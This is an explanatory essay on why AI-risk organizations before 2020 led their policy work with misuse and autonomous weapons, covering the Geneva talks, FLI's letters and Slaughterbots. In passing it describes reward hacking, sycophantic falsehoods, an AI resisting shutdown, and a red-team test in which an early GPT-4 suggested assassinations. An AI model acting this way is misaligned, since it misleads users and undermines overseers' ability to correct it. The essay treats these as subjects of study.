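# Why AI-risk organizations' policy work before 2020 focused on misuse and autonomous weapons

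## The organizations, and the kinds of risk they distinguished

AI-risk organizations are groups founded or funded largely out of concern about catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Five matter most for the years before 2020: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Massachusetts, and OpenAI in its early years. Several also worked on pandemics or nuclear war. Their distinctive fear about AI was of a machine more capable than people and outside human control. But when they addressed governments in those years, they talked mostly about criminals and states that might use AI to do harm, and about weapons that choose their own targets.

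### Five organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI, the oldest of these organizations, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, they at first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Within a few years they came to think such a system would be dangerous unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. Its main dealings with government before 2020 came in 2016, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held workshops on AI and asked the public for comments. MIRI sent people to the workshop on safety and control and filed a written submission. Policy became central to its work only under a new strategy that MIRI (2024) announced.

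The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up FHI in 2005, and for some years its researchers wrote mainly about the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024), in the insider history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, traces the turn to AI to a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. Its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller on how machines smarter than people might escape control. Policy work grew after 2017, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined to start a Governance of AI Program, which became FHI's largest team. Sandberg lists eight staff whom the UK Parliament invited to speak, though he gives no dates and some of them specialized in biological risk. Dafoe also spoke to the European Parliament's sub-committee on security and defence.

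The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded CSER in November 2012. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the plan covered biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change, but Price had become involved through a conversation about AI. Tallinn told him that in pessimistic moments he considered an AI accident a likelier cause of his own death than cancer or heart disease. Price used the example of gorillas to explain the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do). People are not hostile to gorillas, but they control the places where gorillas live and arrange those places to suit themselves.

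The centre was slow to get going, and its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. Its policy work over the next few years included a parliamentary group on future generations, written advice to the European Commission on AI, participation in the 2018 United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, and a workshop with FHI that led to a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. This list comes from a University of Cambridge case study, *Existential Risk*. The activities are easy enough to check, but the case study was written for a national assessment that rewards universities for influence outside academia, so its claims about how much they changed deserve some caution.

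FLI launched at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014, with Tallinn again among the founders. In January 2015 it brought about 80 researchers, executives and academics to Puerto Rico, and most of them signed an open letter asking for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million. FLI received nearly 300 applications for funding, and 37 teams shared the first $7 million (Conn, 2015). In July 2015 FLI also published a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which became its best-known cause with governments. FLI's *Our history* also lists the Asilomar Principles of 2017, a set of general rules for AI that California's legislature endorsed the following year, and work in support of the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons.

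OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Musk among its founders. It was the only one of the five whose main business was building AI systems. It too sent comments to the White House in 2016 (MIRI 2016). In 2019 it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse.

The five organizations overlapped a good deal in people and funding. Tallinn helped found two of them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was FHI's administrator before he became CSER's first executive director, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million from FLI's first round of grants. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, helped fund that round and also became FHI's most important funder, with a single grant of £13.3 million in 2018. So if all five emphasized the same risks to governments, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent judgements would be.

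### What counts as policy work

Policy-facing work here means reports, testimony, campaigns and publication decisions that an organization addressed to governments or the public. It does not include technical papers, even if an official could have read them. A decision to withhold a model counts because the laboratory announces it, gives reasons, and expects people outside the field to draw conclusions.

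Some documents are hard to classify as either technical or policy work. FLI's letter of January 2015 was public and much reported, but it asked for research, so it belongs mostly on the technical side. The research agenda that Dafoe wrote for FHI's governance program covers the technical possibilities and constraints for AI, the political dynamics between firms, governments and publics, and what an ideal system of governance would look like. Its readers, though, were scholars who might take up the subject. Neither document shows what the organizations chose to tell policymakers.

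### Misuse, accidents, misalignment and structure

*Misuse*, or malicious use, is people deliberately using AI to harm others. The system works as its user intends. For example, a swindler asks a language model for a hundred convincing fake emails from a bank, and the model writes them.

*Accident risk* is the risk of unintended harm from an AI system. Suppose the bank itself uses the model to answer customers. If the model misreads a question in a dialect rare in its training data and gives someone the wrong payment date, it causes harm that neither the bank nor the developer intended.

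*Misalignment*, in which a system pursues goals its designers or users did not intend, is one source of accidents. Suppose the developer trained the model by rewarding answers that people rated highly. People tend to like answers that are confident and agree with them, so the model may learn to give such answers whether or not they are true. Greater capability would probably fix the wrong payment date, but it would make this model better at pleasing people with falsehoods. Worries about AGI come largely from this kind of failure, extended to systems that people could no longer correct.

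*Structural risk* is harm whose root cause is the way AI changes incentives, rather than a malicious user or a faulty system. Suppose several firms have similar AI models. Each would like six more months of testing but expects its rivals to release first and take the customers, so they all release early. This leads to more fraud and more misleading answers, and dismissing one engineer or arresting one swindler would do little to change that.

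These kinds of risk overlap more than the example suggests. If the developer had trained the model to refuse fraud, writing the swindler's emails would follow the user's intentions but not the developer's, so whether the episode involves misalignment depends on whose intentions count. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) settles this by defining alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. On that definition, better alignment lowers the risk of both accidents and misuse by customers, but it does nothing about a developer with bad intentions, who gains from an obedient system. The paper also describes a case where serving the user raised the danger. A tester of an early GPT-4, which had been trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless, posed as an anti-AI radical, and the model suggested assassinating named leaders of the field.

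Negligence also fits poorly into the division between accident and misuse. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* understood the objection to be that "accident" makes events sound blameless, when much of the risk of extinction might come from events that nobody intended but somebody negligently allowed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed, noting that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" was the word that suggested nobody was to blame.

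The bigger difficulty in working out what policymakers heard is the breadth of the word "accident". It covers both a car that misreads a road sign and a superhuman system that resists being switched off, so an official who had heard about accidents had not necessarily heard about misalignment. Contributors to *An intervention to shape policy dialogue*, an online discussion of the phrase "AI accidents", thought it sounded less strange than talk of superintelligence, but one objected that AI researchers could warmly agree to prevent accidents while thinking only of self-driving cars. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, opened with the fragility of machine learning in cars, power plants and weapons platforms.

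Researchers had a more exact treatment to hand. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues, several of them at Google and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They sorted the causes into five research problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

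- The robot knocks over a vase because its instructions mention only the dirt (harmful side effects).
- It earns its reward for a tidy room by covering the mess so that it cannot see it (reward hacking).
- Its owner can check its work only now and then, so it must learn from very little feedback (scalable oversight).
- It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
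- It carries habits from the office where it trained onto a factory floor (a shift in conditions).

The first two are small-scale examples of misalignment, since the robot pursues exactly the goal it has and the goal is wrong. The paper mentioned superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives but set them aside, arguing that accidents could be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios. Writing for governments was therefore not the only reason to prefer near-term, demonstrable risks, since some of the people closest to the problem thought this focus made for better science.

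### What the two-way division missed

By the end of the decade, most discussions of AI policy sorted risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called this the prevailing approach and added a third, structural perspective. Lawfare, an American website about national security and law, published the article on 11 February 2019. Both held positions at FHI's governance centre, and they thanked FHI and OpenAI for institutional support.

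They thought the two-way division was useful but said it focused attention on the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Remedies then target that same step, by keeping the tool from criminals or making engineers more careful. They asked how much the risk would fall if that one person or system behaved differently. In many situations, they argued, it would hardly fall, much as removing the skier who set off an avalanche leaves the slope as steep as before.

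Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the railways of 1914 as a historical illustration. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis that many states approached defensively into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as intended and nobody was misusing them, so the danger would have fit neither of the two usual categories.

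AI can create risk by changing its surroundings. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side keeping enough weapons safe to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and missiles, a state might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to use them early in a crisis. The resulting war could be fought without any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible this scenario was.

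Influence can also run the other way, from surroundings to AI. Their example was Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. What looked like a technical failure was caused in good part by the incentives around the engineers. Regulators and courts can change such incentives within a country, but there is no equivalent authority between states, and the authors wanted historians and social scientists to join the work on norms that might partly stand in for one.

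Zwetsloot and Dafoe took their standard example of an accident from self-driving cars, and they mentioned neither AGI nor the possibility of a system with goals nobody gave it. This may mean very little, since the article was short and written for security readers. But the article came from the centre whose own research agenda was about the transition to advanced AI.

### The puzzle, and its main qualification

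Groups like these were first concerned with the risk from AI systems that no one was using maliciously, but they became known in government for their warnings about malicious use. The usual account therefore reverses their emphasis. Looking back on FHI's governance research, Sandberg writes that it focused mainly on risk from AI systems "with no human maliciousness", and then mentions the 2018 report on malicious use as something FHI also did.

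However, the same groups also published on misalignment for researchers throughout, under their own names. Bostrom argued in 2012 that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular set of goals, and that systems with very different goals may find the same dangerous steps useful. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong of FHI and three MIRI researchers wrote about corrigibility, the problem of building a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. FLI's second round of grants, in 2018, was specifically for work on keeping AGI safe and beneficial.

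The organizations also raised the subject with officials. MIRI's written submission to the White House in 2016 opened with the control of systems that surpass people in general reasoning. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) then welcomed the government's own report, which recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they might bring. Officials could easily have found out what these organizations feared most, so concealment is a poor explanation for why the organizations usually led with something else.

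## The campaign against autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2018

Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. FLI joined the campaign against them late. Human rights organizations had started it out of concern for civilians, and one of them drew in the AI scientist Stuart Russell more or less by accident.

### An email from Human Rights Watch

Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. He had spent more than a decade working on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty, and he belonged to a regional committee of Human Rights Watch. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) recalled a "puzzling email" from the organization in February 2013, asking him to support a new campaign against killer robots. Human Rights Watch feared that the robots might shoot children playing with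 toy guns, and that they would lack the compassion that sometimes keeps a soldier from killing civilians. Russell replied that computer scientists could perhaps start with a professional code of conduct, including a rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people.

He told the story slightly differently in a 2023 interview with Zeta Alpha, saying that the email went to the whole regional committee, which is why he called his involvement "a strange accident". He also remembered replying that he disagreed with the campaign's arguments but supported a ban anyway, because these weapons would become weapons of mass destruction. He may have sent both replies. But the 2022 essay dates the argument about mass destruction to his preparation for a UN meeting in 2015, so in the interview he probably combined two years of thinking into one reply.

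On either version, Human Rights Watch was already campaigning before Russell became involved. Governments also agreed in 2013 to discuss the weapons at the UN, and FLI did not launch until May 2014. AI-risk organizations therefore cannot have invented the issue as a stand-in for misalignment that officials would find easier to hear about. Russell's work on the test ban and his membership of Human Rights Watch also gave him reasons to care about arms control that were unrelated to AI risk. This history does less to explain why FLI took up the cause and stayed with it for years. FLI may have seen a weapons treaty as practice for governing AGI, but that explanation needs separate evidence.

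### The forum in Geneva

The issue reached governments through a report on lethal autonomous robotics that Christof Heyns, a UN human rights rapporteur, published in 2013. Arms control officials do not usually read such reports. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a set of replies to Russell's essay, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament at the time recalled bringing this one to their attention and then needing a "home" for the discussion. The discussion went to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. One protocol had banned blinding lasers before anyone had fully developed them, which set a precedent for acting early.

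In 2013 the treaty's members agreed only that experts should meet informally to discuss what the new technology might mean for the treaty, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Those meetings took place from 2014 to 2016. A formal group of governmental experts has led the talks since 2017. Its first mandate, which Bruun quotes in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, was to explore and agree on "possible recommendations on options", still several steps away from a treaty on these weapons.

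The CCW works by consensus, so any state can veto continuing the talks, and any participating state can block the expert group from adopting a report. The United Nations (2022) wrote the rule explicitly into the group's later mandate. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) quotes Ireland's complaint, made in a CCW dispute over incendiary weapons, that consensus had given this power to a small number of states. The same rule applies to the talks on autonomous weapons, which have not yet produced a treaty.

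The consensus rule made it more important for campaigners to persuade governments that opposed a ban than to recruit more supporters. By April 2018, 26 countries had announced support for some type of ban, but another 26 would have made little difference as long as the United States or Russia objected.

Governments also disagreed about what autonomy meant. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported in July 2015 that some governments at that year's meeting thought existing weapons already qualified as autonomous, while Britain maintained that autonomous weapons "do not and may never" exist (CNAS, 2015). Russell had tried to settle the matter in Geneva that April with the example of a chess program. Its programmers write the code and start it, but they do not choose the moves, and the game soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. A weapon is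 autonomous in the same sense, even without self-awareness or evil intent, if it picks targets using information that its operator did not have at launch.

Paul Scharre of CNAS, a former US Army Ranger, had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. He accepted much the same definition but doubted that an engineer could use it to decide what to build. In the Future of Life Institute's 2018 podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*, he described a missile that a soldier fires at a tank and that uses its own radar to hit the tank as it moves. A person has still in effect chosen the target if the missile can search for one minute within one kilometre, but a missile that can search for eight hours over a thousand kilometres is a different kind of weapon. Scharre knew of no obvious place to draw the line between the two, and thought the right place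 would differ for tanks in a city and ships at sea.

### From poor aim to mass destruction

Human Rights Watch's early argument was based on the principle of distinction, a rule in the laws of war that forbids attacking civilians or using inherently indiscriminate weapons. A robot that killed a child after mistaking a toy for a rifle would break this rule. In the terms used earlier, this was a worry about accident risk, because nobody would have intended the death.

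Russell came to regard the focus on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake. He told Zeta Alpha that AI researchers take the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants as something of an insult, and bet that the field can solve the problem. If it does, the objection becomes an argument for the weapons. American and British delegates in Geneva were already arguing that automated target identification could be faster and more precise, and so reduce the risk to civilians.

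The humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons assumes that armies would use them in the same places and against the same people as they now use soldiers or piloted drones. In *Robots in war*, an article for the World Economic Forum's January 2016 meeting, Russell compared this to assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they would once have thrown spears. He also thought it inconsistent that supporters believed trained soldiers from law-abiding countries broke the rules of war often enough for robots to improve on them, yet seemed to expect dictators and terrorists to make their own robots follow those rules.

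Russell's alternative argument was about scale. A weapon is scalable, in his sense, if its owner can do more damage by having more of it. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but only with a million soldiers to carry them and something close to a state to feed and supply the soldiers. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to buy and program them. Because AI would replace the human operator, each weapon could also be small. Russell imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, which is enough to kill a person at close range. A standard shipping container could hold a million of them.

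The owner of such a swarm could also program it to kill only certain people, such as every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60 or every member of an ethnic group, and leave the buildings standing. A conflict could become a catastrophe without crossing an obvious threshold, since the same weapons could kill ten people or a hundred thousand. In the 2023 interview Russell noted that landmines, which contain far more explosive, sell for about $6. At that price a million weapons would cost around $6 million, which a terrorist group could afford. He called the container of a million drones a speculative scenario, and the price is a guess based on landmines. But removing the operator removes a limit on how many weapons one person can use, whatever the exact number of drones or their price.

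The argument changed gradually. Russell's article of January 2016 opened with footage of robots hunting down unarmed children, similar to Human Rights Watch's first email, and he still thought that robots of the time probably could not comply with the laws of war. He then turned to scalability as the main strategic danger. The existing campaigners found the new argument useful. Within about a week of FLI's open letter of July 2015, Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, published *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* in Scientific American.

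This shift took Russell away from the part of the subject closest to AI safety. He could have used the robot that kills a child by mistake to teach diplomats about misalignment. Instead he moved towards a machine that does what a murderous owner intends, which is misuse. He still had some concern about control. In 2016 he wrote that autonomous weapons fighting each other would have to adapt quickly and would therefore be unpredictable, and that many military analysts feared an accidental war resembling a stock market "flash crash". But he raised these points after scalability and gave them one paragraph.

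### The appeal to self-interest

Russell had moral arguments against autonomous weapons. The Martens Clause in international humanitarian law invokes "the dictates of the public conscience" to protect people in cases that specific rules do not cover, and he was struck by how seriously senior officers took their responsibility for life and death. But he did not think that morality and honour alone would move the governments that mattered, especially as they distrusted each other's. A government may agree that machines should not decide whom to kill and still expect its rivals to build them. For his 2015 address to the CCW, he therefore looked for an argument that would hold even for a government that cared only about its own security.

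Russell's precedent was biological weapons. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson that these weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass killing. Richard Nixon, convinced that they would reduce American security, renounced them unilaterally in 1969. The reasoning applies best to strong states. A country that has paid for aircraft carriers and tanks loses much of its advantage if small groups can buy weapons of mass destruction, so it gains from stopping such weapons even if it would have been the first to have them. Russell hoped that the United States and Britain would see that they had already accepted this argument.

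His appeal to self-interest first failed in Geneva, with the Americans and British, the audience he had designed it for. By his own account, the talk made him "extremely popular" with the Cuban, Pakistani and Venezuelan ambassadors, but the American and British delegates did not warm to him. He suspected that they wanted to keep their military superiority over any enemy who might develop AI weapons.

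*Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a later paper by a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who also worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that the great powers could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones, which they thought did the same job better. Autonomous weapons may come to do things that no other weapon can, in which case a major power that gave them up could not replace them. This seems a serious problem for the analogy with Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, at least when it is applied to every kind of autonomous weapon. The paper proposes trying to stop advanced versions from spreading, with norms against their use as a second line of defence.

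This problem is less serious for the small antipersonnel drones that worried Russell most. In late 2019 Max Tegmark, the physicist who was FLI's president, invited supporters and opponents of a ban to his house in Boston. After much disagreement, they considered banning only weapons below a certain size and explosive payload, modeled on an 1868 declaration that outlawed exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Major powers could have kept their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thought this was better than nothing but feared it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pressing against the size limit.

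### The two open letters of 2015

After the Geneva meeting in April, AI researchers who supported a treaty decided that presentations would not be enough. Russell's argument in an article for Nature grew into an open letter, which FLI organized. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced the letter on 28 July at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the aim was to "help move the UN talks along".

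The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". It predicted that such weapons would be feasible within years and argued that an arms race was virtually inevitable if any major power pressed ahead. Because the weapons needed no rare materials, they would become cheap and reach the black market, terrorists, dictators and warlords. Much of this is Russell's argument about scale, although the letter does not call the weapons a means of mass destruction. Its best-known line predicts that they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Six months later, Russell used the Kalashnikov as his example of a weapon that does *not* scale. Both comparisons are fair, because the letter's is about price and availability, while Russell's is about how many people it takes to use a million rifles.

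The signatories also wrote that most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons and did not want others to tarnish the field and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI. Russell repeated the warning about a backlash on American public radio that day. A signatory could want to protect the reputation of AI research without holding any view about superintelligence.

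FLI had issued another letter in January 2015, after its Puerto Rico conference. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* called for research into making increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It was addressed to researchers and asked governments for nothing. Many prominent people signed both letters, including Russell, Walsh, Tegmark, Musk, Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

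The January letter does not mention autonomous weapons, but the longer document attached to it does. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted that document under nearly the same title, and listed weapons among short-term questions of law and ethics, between machine ethics and privacy. They asked whether the weapons could be made to comply with humanitarian law, whether they might make governments more willing to fight or start wars by accident, and, if states should ban them, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough and enforce the ban. A separate part, a few pages away, dealt with systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and with how to verify a system that repeatedly modifies itself. A ban was thus one open question among many in January. By July Russell and Tegmark were calling for one, and their appeal left out the problems of advanced AI.

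The existing campaign also contributed to this. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*, FLI invited Heather Roff of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to its first big conference, in Puerto Rico, where she gave a presentation on autonomous weapons. The committee had co-founded the campaign. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark credited Roff with feedback on their document.

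Journalists sometimes conflated the January and July letters. GBH's public radio report *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) described the July letter as a more forceful statement of concerns from "a similar letter in January". A listener could easily have concluded that the January signatories were already worried about weapons.

Both letters kept collecting signatures after their launch, so the reported counts vary by date. More than 1,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed the July letter when it launched. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015), a post dated 29 July, gave over 1,700 researchers and 11,000 others. An update for 15 January 2016 in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) gives 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others. Russell's 2022 essay gives 4,667 and nearly 27,000 when describing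 the July 2015 launch, which makes the initial response look more than twice as large as it was. FLI's page for the letter later showed 34,378 signatures in all. The January letter had just over 70 signatures on 11 January 2015, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted more than 4,000 a week later, and FLI's page eventually showed 11,251.

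The figures show that a call for a ban could attract at least as much support among AI researchers and the public as a call for safety research. They cannot show that the signatories cared more about weapons than about safety, because news of the UN talks helped the July letter gain support and signing it required nothing further of most people.

### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

Russell gave dozens of presentations, took part in hundreds of media interviews and events, and led a delegation of scientists to the White House. A recurring obstacle was that journalists illustrated stories about autonomous weapons with the Terminator, the humanoid killing machine from the films. He thought this misled people into believing that the weapons were science fiction, when the components already existed, and that the danger was Skynet, the software that controls the Terminators, "becoming conscious,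 hating humans, and trying to kill us all". He said that had never been a real problem.

Russell took the risk from advanced AI seriously. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with a co-author, defended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* against the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had used a survey to argue that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. The danger Bostrom described requires only a capable system with the wrong goal, not one that is conscious or hates people. But that distinction takes some explaining, and a weapons campaigner had good reason to avoid the subject, because any mention of machines escaping control would have made people think of the Terminator again.

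In 2017 Russell made the film *Slaughterbots* with the film company Space Digital and money from FLI, to show what he meant. In one storyline, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny quadcopter and promotes it for selective mass attacks. In the other, unknown attackers use such drones against the US Congress and against university students in several countries. The film premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017 and soon had millions of views. Russell was pleased that stills from it gradually replaced images of the Terminator in news stories.

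The Russian ambassador asked angrily why the meeting was discussing science fiction when such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell later answered this objection by pointing to the Kargu, a drone from a Turkish manufacturer that could attack autonomously. In one account he says the company revealed it earlier in 2017, and in another he says it did so three weeks after the meeting. He also told Zeta Alpha that everything in the film was already on sale, which was an overstatement. The current Kargu is the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive. It supports his claim that autonomous attack was feasible, but it is very different from a container holding a million tiny drones, and he said in the same interview that nobody had yet begun manufacturing on a massive scale.

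Scharre published the most detailed criticism in December 2017. He called the film effective propaganda in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), but thought it failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters (2018) quoted the four assumptions that he found in it:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defences against the drones exist.
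- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch coordinated attacks on a large scale.

He judged these to range from questionable to "completely fanciful". But he thought terrorists already had access to the basic technology, which weakens the case that a treaty would keep it from them.

Russell, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn replied point by point. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, published on 2 February 2018, Scharre thanked them and said he wanted to clarify the disagreement for readers more than to continue the argument. He wrote that people could agree about what was technically feasible and still differ over what would happen, and that these differences had as much to do with politics, sociology and the way institutions react as with engineering.

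Russell's side of the dispute is clearer in his interview for Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019). He granted that no spy agency or inspectorate could find everyone who built a few drones. But swarms required mass production, which he thought a treaty would help prevent. It would stop countries and companies from making swarms openly, and inspections like those for chemical weapons could detect secret attempts at large-scale production. Without a ban, he argued, legal manufacture could make swarms as easy to buy as assault rifles.

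Russell and Scharre both accepted that a determined group could make a few lethal drones whatever the law said. They disagreed about whether states would produce them by the million, and whether those states would then lose control of them. Scharre's first assumption, mass production, is the most important, because the other three hardly matter without it. Russell's argument only needed mass production to be plausible enough to justify prevention, but the film presented it as almost certain. On this evidence, I think Scharre was right about the film, but showing that a scenario is unlikely does not show that a treaty against it would be pointless. Russell's case for inspections also does not answer the point about defences, since governments might learn to stop small drones more cheaply than they could police the factories.

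Other critics disagreed about whether the film's threat was realistic. Peter Lee, who studies politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, wrote in *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins* that the film was the product of an overactive imagination and risked causing panic. A writer for Lawfare considered the threat entirely real, estimated that the weapons would be easy to mass-produce, and concluded that they were inevitable.

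### The 2018 pledge

The Geneva talks were making little progress, so FLI turned to what researchers and companies could do without governments. On 18 July 2018, at a conference in Stockholm, Tegmark announced a pledge whose signatories promised not to help anyone build, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons. In *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, Conn (2018) gave the first count as more than 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals. By 31 July FLI reported over 220 organizations and 2,800 individuals, and its page for the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) later showed 5,218 signatures.

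The pledge closely resembled the code of conduct that Russell had suggested to Human Rights Watch five years earlier. It also put the moral argument first again. The signatories declared that nobody should delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine, before adding the "pragmatic argument" that the weapons would destabilize every country. That order suited the new audience, because engineers can refuse the work without having to weigh what rival states will do, as diplomats must. The approach was limited, however, because the pledge bound only those who signed it. Google DeepMind was the best-known organization to sign, and Conn's announcement named no arms manufacturer.

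Tegmark spoke of stigmatizing and preventing the "abuse" of AI, which framed the problem as misuse. Conn went further when she introduced FLI's podcast at the end of July. She told listeners that most signatories agreed that malicious AI was the last thing they worried about, and that "No one thinks the Terminator is in our future." Taken literally, this was consistent with FLI's views on advanced AI, because a misaligned system need not be malicious. But a listener who knew nothing else about FLI would probably have concluded that the experts were not worried about losing control of AI.

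## Autonomous weapons as a rehearsal for governing AGI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, gave the institute's fullest account of why a group worried about AGI should work on autonomous weapons. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre (2020) called the governance of these weapons "a dry-run, and precedent, for governance of AGI". He was addressing effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. FLI had the impression that some of them thought autonomous weapons were unimportant.

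The post appeared in November 2020, more than five years after FLI's open letter calling for a ban, so Aguirre was defending a choice FLI had already made. His new readers cared a great deal about advanced AI, which gave him a reason to stress the connection. He wrote that the stakes he described had motivated FLI's advocacy, and as a founder he was in a position to know. Still, the post is better evidence of how FLI's leaders understood their work in 2020 than of why they began it.

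### What weapons and AGI have in common

The first parallel between autonomous weapons and AGI is the race to build them. A country or company that thinks coming second would be a catastrophe will neglect safety to come first. Aguirre thought arms races were easy to lose and very hard to win, because a state can lose by falling behind, or even by keeping up if the competition endangers everyone. This structural risk arises in much the same way whether states are building drones or AGI.

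Aguirre thought states could avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. In a poll of AI researchers on FLI's Asilomar Principles, the principle against such a race received the most support. A public survey commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found 61% of people opposed to the weapons and 22% in favour. Few if any arms manufacturers were yet making money from the kinds of weapon that a treaty might prohibit. Aguirre concluded that these weapons offered military powers the easiest available chance to agree on limits to AI.

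Governments and armed forces are also certain to be involved in autonomous weapons, and may well be involved in AGI. Bodies that already work on AI governance, such as the OECD and international standards organizations, tend to exclude military questions because doing so makes agreement easier. Aguirre worried that these bodies would therefore have no experience with the national interests and military power that would dominate the most dangerous kind of race for AGI.

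He expected secrecy in both fields too, though he said little about its effects. Readers had discussed secrecy under an earlier post on the same forum, in which Kyle Bogosian, a former artillery soldier, argued against campaigning. One suggested that states would find it harder to share information and coordinate as AI became more important to their armed forces. A reply cited a model by Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong in which uncertainty about rivals' capabilities makes a race safer, so secrecy could help if the model is right.

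Loss of control was the closest parallel to misalignment, and the public campaign had mostly avoided it. Aguirre wrote that early versions of both technologies are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later versions because they are competent. He gave the example of a commander who orders an autonomous weapon to do something illegal. If the weapon can refuse, people may be unable to correct it, but if it can't, it removes a barrier that human soldiers sometimes provide. Aguirre also hoped that officers who learned not to assume that AI does what its makers want would be as cautious about other powerful systems.

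He inferred from these parallels that a weapons treaty would help with governing AGI. Governing AGI will probably require rival states and their armed forces to cooperate, and the institutions and habits for doing so will take time to develop. A weapons treaty would require the same sort of cooperation on an easier problem. States that managed it would then have a precedent and people with relevant experience.

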